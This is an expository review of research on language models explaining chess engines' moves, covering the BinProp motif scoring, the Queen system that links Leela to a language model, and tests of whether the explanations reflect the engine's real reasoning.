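Press and Golubev score an explanation by whether its ideas carry over to positions its writer has not seen. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns and an alternative loses it. They had Stockfish 18 generate many continuations from each position and kept only the final positions that were quiet. Final positions that follow the best move and keep the advantage are positives, and those that follow the alternative are negatives. They also made "nearby negatives", which follow the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake, so they look much like the positives.

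A language model is given four positive and four negative example boards and proposes a motif, a short program that returns true or false for any board. The motif is then tested on eight new positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies. A motif that returns true on seven of the eight positives, false on all eight negatives and false on only three of the eight nearby negatives scores 3/8, or 37.5 per cent.

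The nearby negatives show which details are irrelevant. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" perfectly separated the positives from the ordinary negatives. But the pawn was still there after White had thrown the advantage away, so it could not explain the advantage.

Language models did badly when they wrote motifs directly. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2 per cent. In Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, the model first builds a library of general motifs. Over 100 rounds, it proposes motifs and receives figures for how often each is true in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. Being ahead in material, for instance, is true in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. BinProp then picks motifs from the library that fit the examples for a particular move. With this method, Fable 5 averaged 29.6 per cent and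 GPT-5.6 Sol 20.5 per cent. One motif in the library of another model, Opus 5, covers the blocked bishop from the first section. It is true when the opponent has a bishop trapped by its own pawns or a knight with few safe squares.

The averages are hard to interpret because even the best is lower than random guessing would achieve. Guessing on each board would average about 35 per cent, since the score is the lowest of three counts out of eight, which is usually two, three or four. Real motifs can score lower because they often give the same answer on all the related boards, so they get one whole group wrong and score zero. Some of BinProp's gain may therefore come from motifs that vary more between boards rather than from better chess ideas.

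High scores for individual motifs are more convincing. GPT-5.5 wrote one directly that requires an advanced White bishop to attack a square next to Black's king. It scored 87.5 per cent, which guessing by coin flip would achieve less than once in 10,000 tries. The averages also have some outside support. When Press and Golubev used random sets of ten motifs as a simple evaluation, higher-scoring sets identified the better of two continuations more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

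Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations. They preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49.8 to 71.5, so they may have had no preference. On questions where at least three quarters of the players agreed, the figure was 68.4 per cent. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved the players' play.

Press and Golubev also scored plans produced by Cui and colleagues' method, and these plans reached only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. The low scores do not mean that the plans are bad, because converting a plan into a true-or-false test of a board removes much of its guidance on how to respond to each of the opponent's replies.

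### A language model connected to Leela

BinProp and the written plans use an engine's moves and evaluations but not its internal activity. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a program that connects a Leela network with 240 million parameters directly to a small general-purpose language model with 3 billion. New components between the language model's layers let it use Leela's internal activity as it writes. Queen produces a recommended move, the line it predicts will follow, and an explanation.

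In the first of three parts of training, the program learned to answer factual questions about a position, such as which pieces stand on a file or which checks are available, including questions about positions several moves ahead. This part changed only the connection and the words for pieces and squares, while Leela and the language model stayed fixed. The program answered 96 to almost 100 per cent of new cases correctly, which shows that the connection gives the language model detailed information about the board.

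Next, the program learned to imitate explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of seven further rounds, it explained the position after each of three promising moves, another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position, and the program trained on the merged explanation. This resembles how AlphaZero's network learns from its own search, but with text in place of numbers.

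Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, on a scale matched to Lichess ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. Each rating is based on only 32 games, so the standard error may be as large as 80 points. Queen is clearly stronger than the other language models, but these games don't show whether it is stronger or weaker than the median grandmaster, who is rated 2730.

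To find out what Leela contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced its network with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They made this comparison only before the seven rounds of improvement:

| Version | Rating | First moves without a mistake, tactical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| With Leela's network | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| With Leela, without the factual questions | 514 | 1.3% |

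Bhaskar and colleagues also give a rating of 514 to a program that lost all 32 of its games, so the figure is best read as "too weak to measure". At this stage the language model evidently could not play without Leela's network, and it had to learn to read the network before it could use it. The comparison does not show how much a version without Leela would have gained from the seven rounds, so we cannot tell how much of the final rating of 2697 is due to Leela and how much to the later training.

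Queen would be expected to score about 97 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol at chess, but its explanations were not better in every respect. GPT-5.6 Sol graded both systems' explanations from 1 to 5. Both averaged 3.51 for covering the important alternatives, while for using chess concepts correctly Queen averaged 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was grading its own work, which may have widened the gap. But Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen is weak at using concepts correctly, and suggest that if an explanation names a pattern that is not on the board, combining explanations can pass the mistake on to the next round.

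### Does a good explanation give the engine's reasons?

Suppose the chess engine Leela avoids an exchange, and a program explains that the exchange would leave a bishop blocked by its own pawns. The explanation may be true of the position and may help a student play better. But Leela may have avoided the exchange because of a checkmate threat three moves later. The explanation would then be useful for teaching chess but wrong about why Leela made that choice.

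BinProp cannot distinguish these cases because it would give the same explanation for any engine that produced the same moves and evaluations, however it computed them. Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the idea reproduces the engine's reasoning.

Schut and colleagues derived their concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, so these are more likely to be concepts AlphaZero uses to choose its moves. Each concept is a direction in that activity. They showed that strengthening a direction can change AlphaZero's moves, but they report this only for familiar strategic themes, not for the new concepts. Their verbal descriptions of the new concepts are less well supported than the directions themselves. They described each new concept by linking it to known ones that tend to occur in the same positions, such as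 space and recapturing. The resulting network contains 29 per cent of all possible links, so a link between two concepts is weak evidence of what either one means.

Queen reads Leela's activity as it writes, but its text is not necessarily Leela's own account. To test whether Queen merely copies Leela's move and adds a justification afterwards, Bhaskar and colleagues gave it 1,000 positions with at least five good moves. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 per cent of them. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because a slightly inaccurate copy would also differ often when several moves are nearly equal. The disagreement also limits what people can learn about Leela from Queen, since an explanation of a move that Leela would not play cannot be Leela's reason for playing it.

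Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version of Queen that learned its first explanations from templates based on Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, instead of from GPT-5.6 Sol. After three rounds of improvement, this version was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for the original at the same point. Both versions used the same Leela network and played well, but they learned to talk about chess from different teachers, so at least part of what Queen writes reflects its teacher and not Leela.

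An intervention could test a particular explanation. If Queen recommends avoiding the exchange because of the blocked bishop, a researcher could move one pawn to free the bishop and check whether the recommendation and the explanation both change. This would test only Queen. To include Leela, the researcher could replace Leela's activity on the bishop's square with activity from the altered position, as Jenner and colleagues did in their study of look-ahead. If Leela then accepts the exchange and Queen stops mentioning the bishop, the explanation probably names something that Leela used. If Leela's choice stays the same, the blocked bishop was not why it avoided the exchange.
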